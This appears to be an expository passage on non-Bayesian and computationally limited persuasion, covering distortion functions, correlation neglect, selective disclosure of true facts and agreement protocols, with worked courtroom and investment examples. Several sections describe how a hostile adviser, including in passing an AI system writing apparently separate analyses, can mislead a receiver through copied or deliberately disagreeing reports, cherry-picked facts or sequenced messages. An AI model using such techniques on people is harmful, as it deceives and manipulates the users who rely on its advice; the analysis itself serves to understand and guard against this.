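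If the client first thought the fund was equally likely to be sound or unsound, she is now as confident that it is sound as she originally was that the adviser was friendly. A client who was 90% sure that the adviser was friendly is now 90% sure that the fund is sound, and one who was 30% sure is now 30% sure. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence. Only information from outside the conversation, such as the fund's performance, can show whose initial view of the adviser was right.

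## What happens when the receiver updates beliefs by a faulty rule?

A receiver can have the right prior, know exactly how the adviser chooses its messages, and still combine the two incorrectly. Suppose a "guilty" result should raise the judge's probability of guilt from 30% to 40%, but she raises it to 50%, so she convicts. Such mistakes can hurt or help the receiver, and one of them lets an adviser make her believe almost anything.

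### Errors as distortions of the correct posterior

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) shows that many common mistakes in updating have the same form. The receiver's belief after a message is a fixed function, called a *distortion function*, of the belief she ought to have. A rule has this form if her belief depends only on how likely the message is in each state relative to the other states, and not on its wording or the other messages she might have received.

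One example is a receiver who, like the cursed receiver, mixes her prior with the correct posterior and so stays too close to the prior. Another is a receiver who follows a rule that David Grether proposed in 1980. With two states, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the message is in one state than in the other. Grether's receiver first raises the prior odds to the power α and the likelihood ratio to the power β. If α is below 1, she gives too little weight to how common each state is, which is called *base-rate neglect*. If β is above 1, she reads too much into the message. Distortion functions also cover a receiver who uses Bayes' rule with the wrong prior.

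The sender can solve its problem almost as before. It can still produce any spread of correct posteriors that averages to the prior, but it has to recalculate its payoff at each one based on what the receiver will do there. The prosecutor only needs to know the correct posterior at which this judge convicts. He brings as many cases as possible to that posterior, so his conviction rate is the prior, 0.3, divided by that posterior. The table gives the results for several judges, all of whom want to convict when the probability of guilt reaches 50%.

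| The judge's rule | Correct posterior at which she convicts | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Weight 0.2 on the prior | 55% | 54.5% | 75.5% |
| Weight 0.4 on the prior | 63.3% | 47.4% | 82.6% |
| Weight 0.6 on the prior | 80% | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| Weight above 0.714 on the prior | never | 0% | 70% |
| Moves twice as far from the prior as she should | 40% | 75% | 55% |
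| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.5) | 39.6% | 75.8% | 54.2% |

The judge who puts a weight of 0.2 on the prior estimates the probability of guilt as 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.5 when it should be 0.55. To convince her, the prosecutor has to accuse fewer innocent people, so she gets more verdicts right than the Bayesian judge. The judge who overreacts is easier to convince, so the prosecutor can accuse 45 of the 70 innocent defendants, compared with 30 for the Bayesian judge. She would do much better to ignore him and acquit everyone.

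A sender facing a Bayesian can replace all its messages with plain recommendations and get the same actions, but this standard simplification fails for some of these receivers. Suppose a patient's symptoms are equally likely to come from infection A, infection B or a virus. Both infections call for antibiotics, and the virus calls for rest. She takes antibiotics if she thinks the chance of a virus is below 50%, but she reads too much into messages (β = 2). Her adviser says "perhaps A" in half of the A cases and 40% of the virus cases, and "perhaps B" in half of the B cases and another 40% of the virus cases. After either message, the chance of a virus is 44%, but she thinks it is 39% and takes antibiotics.

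If the adviser merges the two messages into "take antibiotics", the chance of a virus is still 44%, but she now thinks it is 56% and refuses. The adviser persuades her by naming a suspected infection, although the right treatment doesn't depend on which infection she has. De Clippel and Zhang prove that with three or more states, plain recommendations can fall short in this way for every version of Grether's rule in which β is not 1.

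### When too much caution helps

The judges who stay close to the prior all decide at least 70% of cases correctly. This follows from the earlier argument for cursed receivers, and *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) proves it for any finite set of states and actions. The cautious judge does better than 70% only because the prosecutor knows how cautious she is. If he assumed she was Bayesian and aimed for a posterior of 50%, she would acquit everyone and get 70% right.

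Pan and colleagues ask how quickly a sender can learn how a receiver responds to its messages. They consider an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud and sees only whether each merchant then ships the order. A warning stronger than necessary is only slightly worse for the marketplace than the ideal one, because the merchant still responds, but a warning that is slightly too weak has no effect. The best strategy therefore starts with warnings that are strong enough and weakens them in small steps until one fails.

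With this strategy, the marketplace's total loss from not knowing the merchant's rule grows no faster than log log T, where T is the number of warnings. As T goes from a thousand to a million, log log T rises only from about 1.9 to 2.6. A receiver therefore can't assume that an adviser she consults often will stay ignorant of how she discounts its advice. If she is merely too cautious, this poses little risk to her, because she does at least as well as she would without advice, whatever the adviser knows.

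However, her caution has to pull her toward the right belief. De Clippel and Zhang also consider a customer who mixes the correct posterior with some other fixed view of a product. Suppose the product's value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and her alternative is worth 0.6. The firm's best strategy is to tell her only whether the value is above some cut-off. The table shows what their formulas give in this case.

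| The customer's fixed view | Weight on it | She buys if the value is above | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| The product is worth 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| The product is worth 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| The product is worth 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| The product is worth 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 (she always buys) | 0.50 |

A prejudice against the product can give her the best possible result, because it forces the firm to recommend only what she should buy. A prejudice in its favour leaves her with less than the 0.60 she would get by never listening to the firm. This suggests that someone taking advice is much safer distrusting what the adviser is selling than being enthusiastic about it.

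### When persuasion harms the receiver

The published version of de Clippel and Zhang (2022) also examines when persuasion harms the receiver. On average, it never harms a Bayesian with the correct prior. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, distinguishes *underreaction*, where the receiver's belief lies between her prior and the correct posterior, from *overreaction*, where it lies beyond the correct posterior. He credits Morris and Shin (1997) and Braghieri (2023) with showing that information never leaves an underreacting receiver worse off than no information. Any receiver who overreacts is worse off with information in some decisions, and the loss has no upper limit.

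In Whitmeyer's example, an investment gains 20 if it succeeds and loses 30 if it fails, so it is worth making only if the chance of success is at least 60%. The investor starts at 50%. A favorable report should raise her to 56%, still too low to invest, but she overreacts and goes to 62.5%. She then invests and loses 1.9 on average. She gets a favorable report in eight cases out of nine, so listening costs her 1.7 per case on average, and this loss grows in proportion to the stakes.

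*The Perils of Overreaction*, from the following year, adds a malevolent principal that knows the receiver's updating rule but not what evidence she has seen. If she overreacts to evidence, the principal can make her expected loss as large as it likes by offering her a deal that no Bayesian would accept, but it cannot exploit a receiver who underreacts.

A receiver who underreacts can still do worse with a more informative source. Suppose the investor's belief always moves only half as far as it should. With one source, the correct probability is 0 a third of the time and 75% otherwise. She moves to 62.5% after the good news, invests, and earns 5 on average. A more informative source splits the good news into two equally likely reports, after which the correct probabilities are 62.5% and 87.5%. She should invest after both, but she moves only to 56% after the weaker one and doesn't invest.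 Her average gain falls to 4.6. Whitmeyer proves that among all distortion rules, Bayes' rule is the only one under which a more informative source is never worse for the receiver and is strictly better in some decision.

### Which faults a sender prefers

De Clippel and Zhang show that whether a sender prefers a receiver who makes mistakes, and which mistakes the sender prefers, depends on the decision. They call a rule *invertible* if different correct posteriors always lead to different beliefs, which is true of most of the rules above. Given any two different invertible rules, one of which may be Bayes' rule, the sender does better under the first in some decisions and under the second in others.

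The proof uses the fact that, for any two different rules, there is a belief that they reach from different correct posteriors or that only one of them can reach. De Clippel and Zhang construct a decision in which the receiver takes a certain action only at that belief. They then choose the sender's payoffs so that the sender gains from this action at one of the two correct posteriors and loses from it at the other. Swapping these payoffs reverses the ranking of the two rules.

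A ranking is sometimes possible for a sender that wants the same action in every state. The prosecutor, for example, always prefers a less cautious judge. But in one of the paper's examples, an employee named Abe prefers a more cautious manager. A new venture is equally likely to be good or bad, and Abe gains 1 from running it if it is good and loses 2 if it is bad. If his manager thinks the probability that it is good is above 80%, she will give it to his colleague Bob, who takes bigger risks. Abe therefore has to hold back some good news to keep her belief from rising above that level.

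With a Bayesian manager, Abe runs the venture in 62.5% of cases, a fifth of which turn out bad, and he earns 0.25 on average. If she puts a weight of 0.1 on her prior, he can raise the correct posterior to 83.3% before she turns to Bob. He then runs the venture in 60% of cases, a sixth of which are bad, and earns 0.30. Her caution lets him tell her more of the truth, and she gains too, because he still runs every good venture but fewer bad ones.

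### Several messages in a row

Splitting information into stages never helps a sender who faces a Bayesian receiver, because the receiver ends up with the same belief either way. Azrieli and Das show in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) that it can help when the receiver distorts her updates, for several standard kinds of persuasion problem.

The judge who puts a weight of 0.2 on the prior shows how this can happen. Suppose she receives two messages and treats her belief after the first as her prior for the second. The first message is strong evidence of innocence and should lower her probability of guilt from 30% to 2%, but she lowers it only to 7.6%. The second message is 21 times as likely if the defendant is guilty, which should raise her probability from 2% back to 30%. Because she starts from 7.6%, she goes to 52% and convicts. The two messages should cancel out, but she ends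 up far above her original prior because she gave the first one too little weight.

She is therefore protected when she considers a single message, or several together, but not when she updates step by step during a conversation. An adviser that wanted to harm her could choose its messages so that she convicted only after sequences like this one. She would then convict defendants who were 70% likely to be innocent, and would do better to ignore the adviser. People usually talk to AI systems over many turns, so this gap matters more for them than for a judge who reads one report.

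With base-rate neglect, even an empty message can change the judge's belief. If α is 0.5, Grether's formula takes the square root of the prior odds at every step. One empty message moves the judge from 30% to 40%, and a second moves her to 45%, after which the prosecutor needs very little evidence. Real people may not respond to empty messages in this way, but they could respond similarly to a long series of weak ones.

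### Mistaking copies for independent evidence

One important mistake that distortion functions do not cover is *correlation neglect*, which means treating related sources as if they were independent. Experimenters have observed it in several settings. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin study a sender who controls all of a receiver's sources. The receiver knows exactly how reliable each source is but assumes that they are independent.

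Suppose a client thinks a fund is equally likely to be sound or unsound. She buys if her probability that it is sound is at least 2/3, sells if it is at most 1/3, and otherwise does nothing. Her hostile adviser wants her to sell sound funds and buy unsound ones. It commits in advance to a rule for choosing between a favourable and an unfavourable report.

With only one report, the client fully understands it, and the adviser can fool her at most a third of the time. She sells only if the report is at least twice as likely for an unsound fund as for a sound one, and buys only if it is at least twice as likely for a sound fund as for an unsound one. The adviser's best option is to write a report that is right two-thirds of the time and misleads her the other third.

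With two reports, the adviser can write one and copy it. The receiver treats the copy as fresh evidence and squares the likelihood ratio, so each report needs a ratio of only √2 to bring her belief to 2/3. A report that is right 58.6% of the time is enough, and it misleads her the other 41.4%. Levy and colleagues call this *amplification*. More copies allow weaker reports, but copying alone cannot mislead her more than half the time, because each report still has to be right more often than it is wrong.

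To get past one half, the adviser makes the reports disagree. Suppose it writes three, each of which is right two-thirds of the time:

| | Three favourable | Two favourable | One favourable | None favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound fund | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Unsound fund | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

If the fund is unsound, half the time she sees two favourable reports and one unfavourable one. She treats the unfavourable report as cancelling one of the favourable ones, and buys because of the other. If the fund is sound, half the time she sees two unfavourable reports and one favourable one, and sells. Each report is still as reliable as she thinks it is, because the adviser picks at random which one will disagree with the others, and the sets in which all three are correct make up for those in which most are wrong.

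This *negative correlation* works because a misleading set needs only a narrow majority of wrong reports. The correct reports in it help maintain each source's record, so the adviser needs fewer honest sets to do so. With more reports, each one can be closer to worthless and the wrong majority can be a smaller share of the total. The table shows how often the adviser can fool her. The figures for three or more copied reports and for a hundred disagreeing ones apply the same method to cases that Levy and colleagues do not work out.

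| Reports | Fooled with copies only | Fooled with disagreeing reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | – |
| 2 | 41% | – |
| 3 | 44% | 50% |
| 10 | 48% | 67% |
| 100 | 49.8% | 89% |

With ten reports, each is right 60% of the time. For a sound fund, all ten are favourable a third of the time, and exactly four are favourable the rest of the time. With a hundred reports, each is right about 53% of the time, and a sound fund usually gets 47 favourable ones. Levy and colleagues prove that as the number of reports grows, the chance of fooling her approaches 100%. The theorem holds for any finite number of states, and the sender can pick a different target belief for each.

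A client who understood the three-report scheme would never be wrong, because an odd number of favourable reports occurs only if the fund is sound, and an even number only if it is unsound. The adviser has therefore not withheld any information from the mistaken client. No distortion function describes her mistake, because the correct posterior is 0 after either two favourable reports or none, but she believes 2/3 after two and 1/9 after none.

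The prosecutor doesn't need disagreement, because he wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can run one investigation and have several witnesses repeat its result. With two witnesses, a judge who thinks they are independent convicts 75.8% of defendants and is right 54.2% of the time, the same as the judge with base-rate neglect. With ten witnesses, she convicts 94.3% and is right 35.7% of the time.

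Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case. Their receiver suspects no correlation between the signals, and they leave open the case of a receiver who suspects a little and might be harder to fool. The sender can produce as many signals as it likes, and it commits to its rule. Without that commitment, a hostile adviser would skip the honest unanimous sets, and its reports would be less reliable than the client believes. Over many funds, a client who gets ten reports on each could notice that the number of favourable ones is always 0, 4, 6 or 10, whereas independent sources would often produce other numbers.

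Commitment is probably the hardest of these assumptions to satisfy. An AI system can easily produce many signals by writing apparently separate analyses, and a person who asks it for several opinions may count them as independent. The three-report scheme would fail if the client averaged the beliefs that each report would give her on its own. Two favourable reports and one unfavourable one would then leave her at 56%, and she would do nothing. De Clippel and Zhang point out that a receiver who averages in this way still has beliefs that average to her prior, which limits what any sender can do to her.

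### Small mistakes in the final choice

A receiver may also form the right belief and then choose slightly badly. Suppose the judge accepts any verdict whose chance of being right is within 10 percentage points of the best one's. Economists call such a verdict an *approximate best response*. Both verdicts qualify when the probability of guilt is between 45% and 55%.

If the judge convicts whenever convicting is acceptable, the prosecutor aims for a 45% probability of guilt. She then convicts two-thirds of defendants and is right 63.3% of the time. If she acquits whenever acquitting is acceptable, he has to aim just above 55%, and she is right about 75.5% of the time. Each verdict is at most 10 points less accurate than the best available one, so no sender can push her accuracy below 60%, and the no-loss guarantee weakens by at most the size of her mistake.

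A careful sender may give the receiver extra protection. De Clippel and Zhang consider a prosecutor who wants to be sure of his convictions but fears that the judge's belief could be off by up to ε in either direction. He aims at 50% plus ε, so the judge gets better evidence merely because she might make a small error.

A small error in how the receiver updates can eliminate the success a sender could otherwise count on. If 30% of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts only when she is certain of guilt, a fully accurate investigation will lead her to convict 30% of defendants. But if the judge might still have a slight doubt after such an investigation, the prosecutor can't be sure of any convictions.

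*Quantal response* treats errors as random and makes costly ones rarer. If convicting has a chance of being right that is d higher than acquitting, the judge convicts with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λd)), where a larger λ means fewer errors. The prosecutor's payoff is now a smooth S-shaped curve instead of a step, and the same concave-curve method gives his best rule:

| λ | Chance she convicts at 60% guilt | Posterior he aims at | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Correct if she ignores him |
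|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 54% | 55% | 74% | 70% |
| 10 | 88% | 62% | 44% | 81% | 69% |
| 5 | 73% | 68% | 38% | 83% | 65% |

The judge who makes more random errors gets more verdicts right, but only if the prosecutor adjusts to her. He can no longer rely on her to convict in borderline cases, so he gives her clearer ones. Whatever he does, her errors lower her accuracy by at most about 0.28/λ, which is 2.8 percentage points if λ is 10.

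There is no comparable limit for the client with correlation neglect. Even if she knows exactly how reliable each report is and chooses optimally given her beliefs, a hostile adviser with enough reports can make her wrong almost every time.

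## What happens when the receiver cannot do the computations?

The client with correlation neglect goes wrong because she uses the wrong rule. Another receiver may have the right prior and know both the adviser's real strategy and the right rule, but still be unable to finish the calculation. The judge needs only one division because she has only two states to consider. Most real decisions depend on many unknown facts, and the work can grow so fast with the number of facts that no computer could complete it.

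### What NP-hard and #P-hard mean

Suppose a buyer is considering buying a company whose books she can't see. The books contain the answers to 40 yes-or-no questions. An inspector who has seen the books issues a certificate if the company meets all of 100 published requirements. Each requirement lists three of the questions with an answer for each, and the company meets it if at least one of those answers matches the books.

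It may be hard to tell whether any company could earn this certificate. Anyone can quickly check a proposed set of 40 answers against the requirements, but finding a set that works may take much longer, because there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, to try. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. Puzzles of the inspector's kind are NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast method, but nobody has proved it.

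A *#P-hard* (pronounced "sharp P hard") problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any such puzzle. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since one exists exactly when the count is above zero.

Both labels describe how the work grows in the worst case as the problem gets larger. A computer can go through the buyer's trillion combinations, but 300 facts would give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. However, many large puzzles are easy because of their structure.

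### Updating on a message

The company gets its certificate, and the buyer wants to know one of the 40 facts, whether the company's pension fund is solvent. The inspector is honest, and the buyer considered every combination of facts equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, her posterior probability that the fund is solvent is the number of qualifying combinations in which it is solvent divided by the total number of qualifying combinations, so she has to count both to get the exact answer.

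Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in *belief networks* is NP-hard. A belief network is a diagram of which facts depend directly on which others, and it lets someone write down probabilities for trillions of states on a single page. The buyer's problem is a small belief network in which each requirement depends on three facts and the certificate depends on all the requirements. Inference is fast in some networks, such as those whose links form no loops and in which each fact depends directly on only a few others.

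The buyer could estimate the answer by drawing combinations at random and keeping those that qualify, but if one in a billion qualifies, she needs about a billion draws to find one. Records of past certifications would help her more. If 80 of the last 100 certified companies had solvent funds, she can start from an estimate of 80% without counting any combinations, but she needs to know the outcomes of many similar cases.

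A buyer with no records can ignore the certificate and do as well as before. But the no-loss guarantee covers only a receiver who acts on the correct posterior, so it doesn't cover a buyer who acts on a guess. An inspector who could do the counting and wrote the requirements could choose ones that sound like evidence of solvency but are in fact evidence against it. The buyer would not know what the certificate meant, even though she knew his full rule.

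### Finding the best strategy and finding an equilibrium

The sender must compute too. When there are few enough states to list, a sender who can commit to a rule can find the best one with a *linear program*, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Dughmi and Xu study what happens when there are too many states to list. If each stock has three possible returns, their financial adviser faces nine states with two stocks, but 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, with 30.

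Dughmi and Xu give a fast method for finding the best rule when the stocks' returns are independent and all follow the same distribution. If the returns are independent but their distributions differ, even computing exactly how much the adviser can gain is #P-hard.

He can still get close to the optimum. Dughmi and Xu's approximate method solves a linear program on a random sample of states, and it works for any distribution he can sample from. His payoff is at most a small amount ε below the best possible, but the method may recommend a stock that is up to ε worse for the investor than her best choice. They prove that, when he can learn about the distribution only by sampling, no fast method can come close to the optimum unless it may also make recommendations that are slightly worse for her. A perfect Bayesian might refuse such a recommendation, but an investor who can't do the calculation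 wouldn't notice the difference, which makes his problem easier.

In cheap talk, babbling is always an equilibrium, but *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* proves that finding the sender's best equilibrium is NP-hard, as is approximating it to within a certain constant. A sender who cannot commit can send only the messages that are best for it in each state. It is also limited to the beliefs that its existing messages produce, because the receiver has no settled way to interpret a new message. The problem could be solved with a linear program under either restriction alone, but the two together make it hard.

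| Task | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Updating on a message | A short list of states; networks without loops and with few direct links per fact | Belief networks in general (NP-hard) |
| Finding the best rule for a sender who can commit | A short list of states; actions with independent, identically distributed payoffs | Actions with independent but different payoffs (#P-hard to solve exactly) |
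| Finding the sender's best cheap-talk equilibrium | A fixed number of states; two actions; a sender who wants the same action in every state | Many states and many actions (NP-hard even to approximate closely) |

The homeowner's game has infinitely many states and actions, but its payoffs follow such a simple formula that she can work out the intervals by hand.

*Algorithmic Cheap Talk* also shows that the sender's best equilibrium never needs more messages than there are states. If the states are few enough to list, an adviser could therefore write its equilibrium down, and a receiver who knew both sides' payoffs could quickly check that neither would gain by deviating. But if the adviser told her that no equilibrium was better for her than babbling, she would have no quick way to check, because deciding whether a better one exists is NP-complete.

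Apart from Cooper's result, this research is mainly about what the sender can compute. The investor in Dughmi and Xu's model updates perfectly and effortlessly on any rule. Computational hardness of this kind may limit how well an adviser can persuade, but the no-loss guarantee doesn't depend on those limits. A more capable adviser would come closer to the outcomes that economists calculate, in which the judge gains nothing from the investigation. The judge would still lose nothing as long as she could do her own computations, but the results don't establish what happens if she can't.

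### Choosing which facts to reveal

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, compares the sender's work with the receiver's. The sender knows several facts and decides which to reveal, and the receiver updates her beliefs on those she hears.

For example, a client considers eleven scenarios for a fund equally likely. It is sound in four of them (S1 to S4) and unsound in the other seven (U1 to U7), so she gives it a 36% chance of being sound. She will buy at 60%. Her adviser knows four true facts, each of which rules out some scenarios:

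| Fact | Sound scenarios it rules out | Unsound scenarios it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S1 | U1, U2, U3 |
| 2 | S2 | U4, U5, U6 |
| 3 | S3 | U1, U4 |
| 4 | S4 | U2, U5 |

If the adviser reveals only facts 1 and 2, S3, S4 and U7 remain, so her belief rises to 67% and she buys. None of the other 15 selections raises her belief above 50%. All four facts together leave only U7, so the adviser has used only true statements to sell her a fund that is certainly unsound.

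The client can check a selection of facts by crossing out the scenarios it excludes and counting the rest, but the adviser may have to go through every combination of facts to find one, since each fact changes what the others imply. Wojtowicz gives a proof that deciding whether any selection can raise the receiver's belief to a given threshold is NP-complete. The printed proof has a gap, because it treats sets with no element common to all of them as if no two of them overlapped. The theorem is still true, as a generalisation of the fund example shows. If the adviser's case fails when any of U1 to U6 is left in, he must rule out all six with as few facts as possible, because each fact also rules out a sound scenario. This is the *set cover* problem, which is known to be NP-complete.

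Wojtowicz uses the result to explain why facts that are already public can persuade people. They would not have found the selection of facts themselves, but they can see that it supports the claim once someone shows it to them. He also suggests the result explains why litigation and public relations have needed so much skilled labour.

The client's one mistake is not asking why she is hearing these two facts. If she knew that the adviser had four facts and wanted a sale, she could treat the missing two as bad news, as the homeowner does with a missing certificate. Wojtowicz's receiver takes the selection at face value, so the result does not apply to the fully rational receiver of the standard models. The client can also check a selection easily only because she can list her scenarios. If she had to use a large belief network, checking a single selection could be hard too.

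### Why more computing power favours the sender

A faster computer hardly helps the client check two facts, but it helps the adviser find selections of facts he would otherwise have missed. Faster computers therefore make persuasion more common but no easier to resist. The client could use a computer to look for the facts he left out, but to search as well as he does, she would need access to the same facts and similar computing power.

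More computing power does little for a sender that checks every possible selection of facts, because each additional fact doubles the number of selections. A computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more facts in the same time. An adviser gains much more from better methods, and it needs only a selection that is good enough. Some cases need hardly any search. In Wojtowicz's example, a sender who wants to show that an average is high simply reports the highest of a set of independent measurements.

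### Announcing one rule and using another

*Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!* (Rubinstein, 2019) studies a sender who lies about its strategy. In one example, a used-car buyer relies on a mechanic's inspection. The mechanic promises to report any problem he finds in an hour, but he secretly favours the seller and always reports that the car is in excellent condition. The buyer interprets the report as if the promise were true.

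In the formal model, two players, Alice and Bob, play a game in which one's gain is the other's loss, and neither knows the exact payoffs. Sam knows the payoffs and wants Alice to win, so he sends both players a message. If he is honest, he announces a rule for choosing his message and follows it. Rubinstein proves that even finding a rule within some fixed distance of the best honest one takes about n^(log n) steps for a problem of size n. For n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with a billion for a method whose time grows as n³. The proof assumes the *exponential time hypothesis*, the hypothesis that puzzles like the inspector's take time that grows exponentially with the number of facts.

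If Sam can announce one rule and follow another, his problem becomes NP-hard. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard even to get within 1 − 2⁻ⁿ of the best result. For n = 20, that margin covers all but about a millionth of the scale, so a fast method could guarantee him almost nothing.

Lying can still be easy in practice. The mechanic needs no calculation to find the best lie, and neither does a prosecutor who reports "guilty" every time. Rubinstein's theorem rules out only a fast method that works for every game, so it doesn't protect receivers in easy games.

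Alice and Bob reason perfectly in this model, but they apply Bayes' rule to the wrong strategy. Rubinstein lists their trust in Sam as a weakness of the model and expects that players would stop believing him if the game were repeated forever. Rubinstein also notes that Sam gains nothing when Alice wins unless he has a private reason to favour her.

### When thinking has a price

A person with limited time has to decide how much to think about a problem. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, describe someone who is asked whether a number is prime. She wins $1,000 if she is right and loses $1,000 if she is wrong, but she can pass and collect $1. Many people would pass on all but the simplest numbers.

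In Halpern and Pass's model, the receiver chooses an algorithm instead of an action. Her payoff depends on the action the algorithm outputs and on how much computation it uses. She may be unsure how long an algorithm will take or whether its answer is right, so she also assigns probabilities to these possibilities, including some that are mathematically impossible.

In the model, help can be valuable even if it would be worthless to a logically omniscient receiver. Suppose a safe contains a number between 1 and 1,000, and learning it is worth $1 million to the receiver. The combination has 40 binary digits, and she has time to try about a million combinations. An adviser offers to tell her the first 20 digits. In the standard calculation this offer is worth nothing, because the digits don't change how likely each number is to be the one in the safe. But without them she has about a one-in-a-million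 chance of opening the safe, worth roughly 95 cents, and with them she is sure to open it.

Halpern and Pass also define the value of a conversation. Suppose a receiver earns $100 for guessing a number between 1 and 100. On her own, she expects to earn $1. If someone answers seven yes-or-no questions, she can find the number by repeatedly halving the range, so this conversation is worth $99. Another informant sends her the product of two large primes and will reveal the number only if she factors the product. The standard calculation still gives $99, but if factoring costs her more than she could win, the conversation is worth nothing to her.

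A form of the no-loss guarantee survives in this model. The receiver can always choose an algorithm that ignores the informant, so if ignoring him takes no extra computation, the conversation can't make her worse off on average. However, she needs the right probabilities for how each algorithm will perform with this informant, and the computation she uses to find the best one must not count against her. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), which reviews the same framework, acknowledges that calculating such probabilities may itself take substantial computation. The model therefore still assumes an ideal reasoner, but one who chooses algorithms instead of actions.

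The effort of reading can also make a receiver easier to mislead. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, a person must guess which of two equally likely states is true from a series of independent reports. Suppose each report is right 70% of the time, a correct guess adds 1 to her payoff, and each report she reads subtracts 0.02. If she decides in advance how many to read, her best choice is five, which makes her right 83.7% of the time and gives her an average payoff of 0.737. Reading seven would make her right 87.4% of the time but lower her average payoff to 0.734.

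Halpern and Pass use this to explain why people give too much weight to early evidence, since someone who has stopped reading can't respond to what comes later. In their model, reports arrive in no particular order. Suppose an adviser gave the receiver 100 reports, 30 of them wrong, and put five wrong ones on top. She would stop after those five and be 98.6% sure of the wrong state, though reading all 100 would have made her almost certain of the right one. Stopping was sensible given the effort of reading more, but she assumed the reports were in no particular order, and a hostile adviser could exploit that.

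### When a limit helps the receiver

Some limits on receivers help them. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) begins with a professor who tells a hiring committee that two of his former students are great. He doesn't admit that one is a bit stronger until the committee says it can interview only one of them.

The same thing happens in the courtroom if the judge may convict at most 40 of every 100 defendants and the prosecutor at least slightly prefers convicting guilty people to convicting innocent ones. He now flags the 30 guilty defendants and only 10 innocent ones instead of 30, because convicting more innocent people would leave fewer convictions for guilty ones. The judge therefore gets 90 verdicts right instead of 70. She would get 80 right with a limit of 50, and all 100 right with a limit of 30.

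Su and colleagues prove that a tighter limit never hurts the receiver when there are two states and two actions, if three conditions hold. The limit must still allow her to act correctly in every case, she must want her action to match the state, and for any given action the sender must prefer the state that matches it. The last condition matters because if the prosecutor preferred to convict innocent people, he would respond to a limit of 40 by flagging 20 guilty and 20 innocent defendants, and the judge would again decide 70 cases correctly. Su and colleagues also give an example with three states in which a tighter limit leaves the receiver strictly worse off, even though the sender's interests partly match hers.

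These limits restrict what the receiver may do, but she still reasons perfectly. The prosecutor also knows about the limits and responds to them. The result therefore gives no reason to think that a receiver would benefit from being unable to calculate.

### How long agreement takes

Aumann's theorem doesn't cover how long two people with a common prior must talk before they agree. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson studies two honest people, also called Alice and Bob, who take turns announcing their current estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an event. He proves that after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, they will agree to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 0.1, this is about a thousand messages. The number does not depend on how much either person knows, and two-bit messages are enough.

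The proof tracks the estimate of an eavesdropper, Charlie, who hears every message but has no information of his own. As long as Alice and Bob are likely to disagree by more than ε, their messages keep moving his estimate by about that much. Each move raises the average square of his estimate by about δε². Since his estimate is never above 1, this can't happen more than about 1/(δε²) times.

Alice and Bob exchange few messages, but working out what each one means takes a lot of computation. Alice has to consider what Bob might know, what he would then think she might know, and so on, for as many levels as there are messages. Aaronson lets ordinary reasoners approximate this by random sampling. They also add some noise to their announcements, so that a tiny error in an estimate doesn't produce a completely different message. Even an observer with unlimited computing power could then barely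 distinguish them from perfect Bayesians.

The time this takes grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), though it does not depend on the number of facts. With ε and δ at 0.1, the proof allows for up to 2,000 messages. Even if Alice took only two samples at each level, she would need more than 10⁶⁰⁰ samples in total. Aaronson concedes that the method is impractical but expects that others could improve it considerably. He concludes that complexity is not a fundamental barrier to agreement.

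*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) finds that two parties can take far longer to agree on what to do than on an estimate. If they announce the action they think is best instead of a probability, they may need arbitrarily many bits to agree, even on problems where another kind of conversation would take only a few bits.

Aaronson's limited reasoners are still honest and share a prior, and each can sample from what the other might know. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) drops the common prior but keeps the other assumptions. In its model, humans and AI systems exchange messages until they roughly agree on one or more objectives. If they have unlimited computing power, they first talk until they build a common prior and then follow a version of Aaronson's method.

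Building the prior can take a number of messages proportional to the number of states, and Nayebi proves that a broad class of protocols cannot avoid this growth. For a question that depends on 30 yes-or-no facts, that means billions of messages, whereas Aaronson's pair, who start with a common prior, would need about a thousand. Much of the speed in Aaronson's result therefore comes from the common prior. A common prior can also be incorrect, so a person could fully agree with an adviser and still be wrong.

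When participants have limited computing power, the running time of Nayebi's method can grow exponentially with the number of states. Even for two parties who already share a prior and need only agree to within 0.5 with probability one half, Nayebi calculates a bound of about 10 to the power of 10¹³ basic steps. That figure mostly reflects how loose the bound is. Two people who ignored all their evidence and both answered 0.5 would immediately meet the same standard, although Aaronson would not count this as a good-faith effort.

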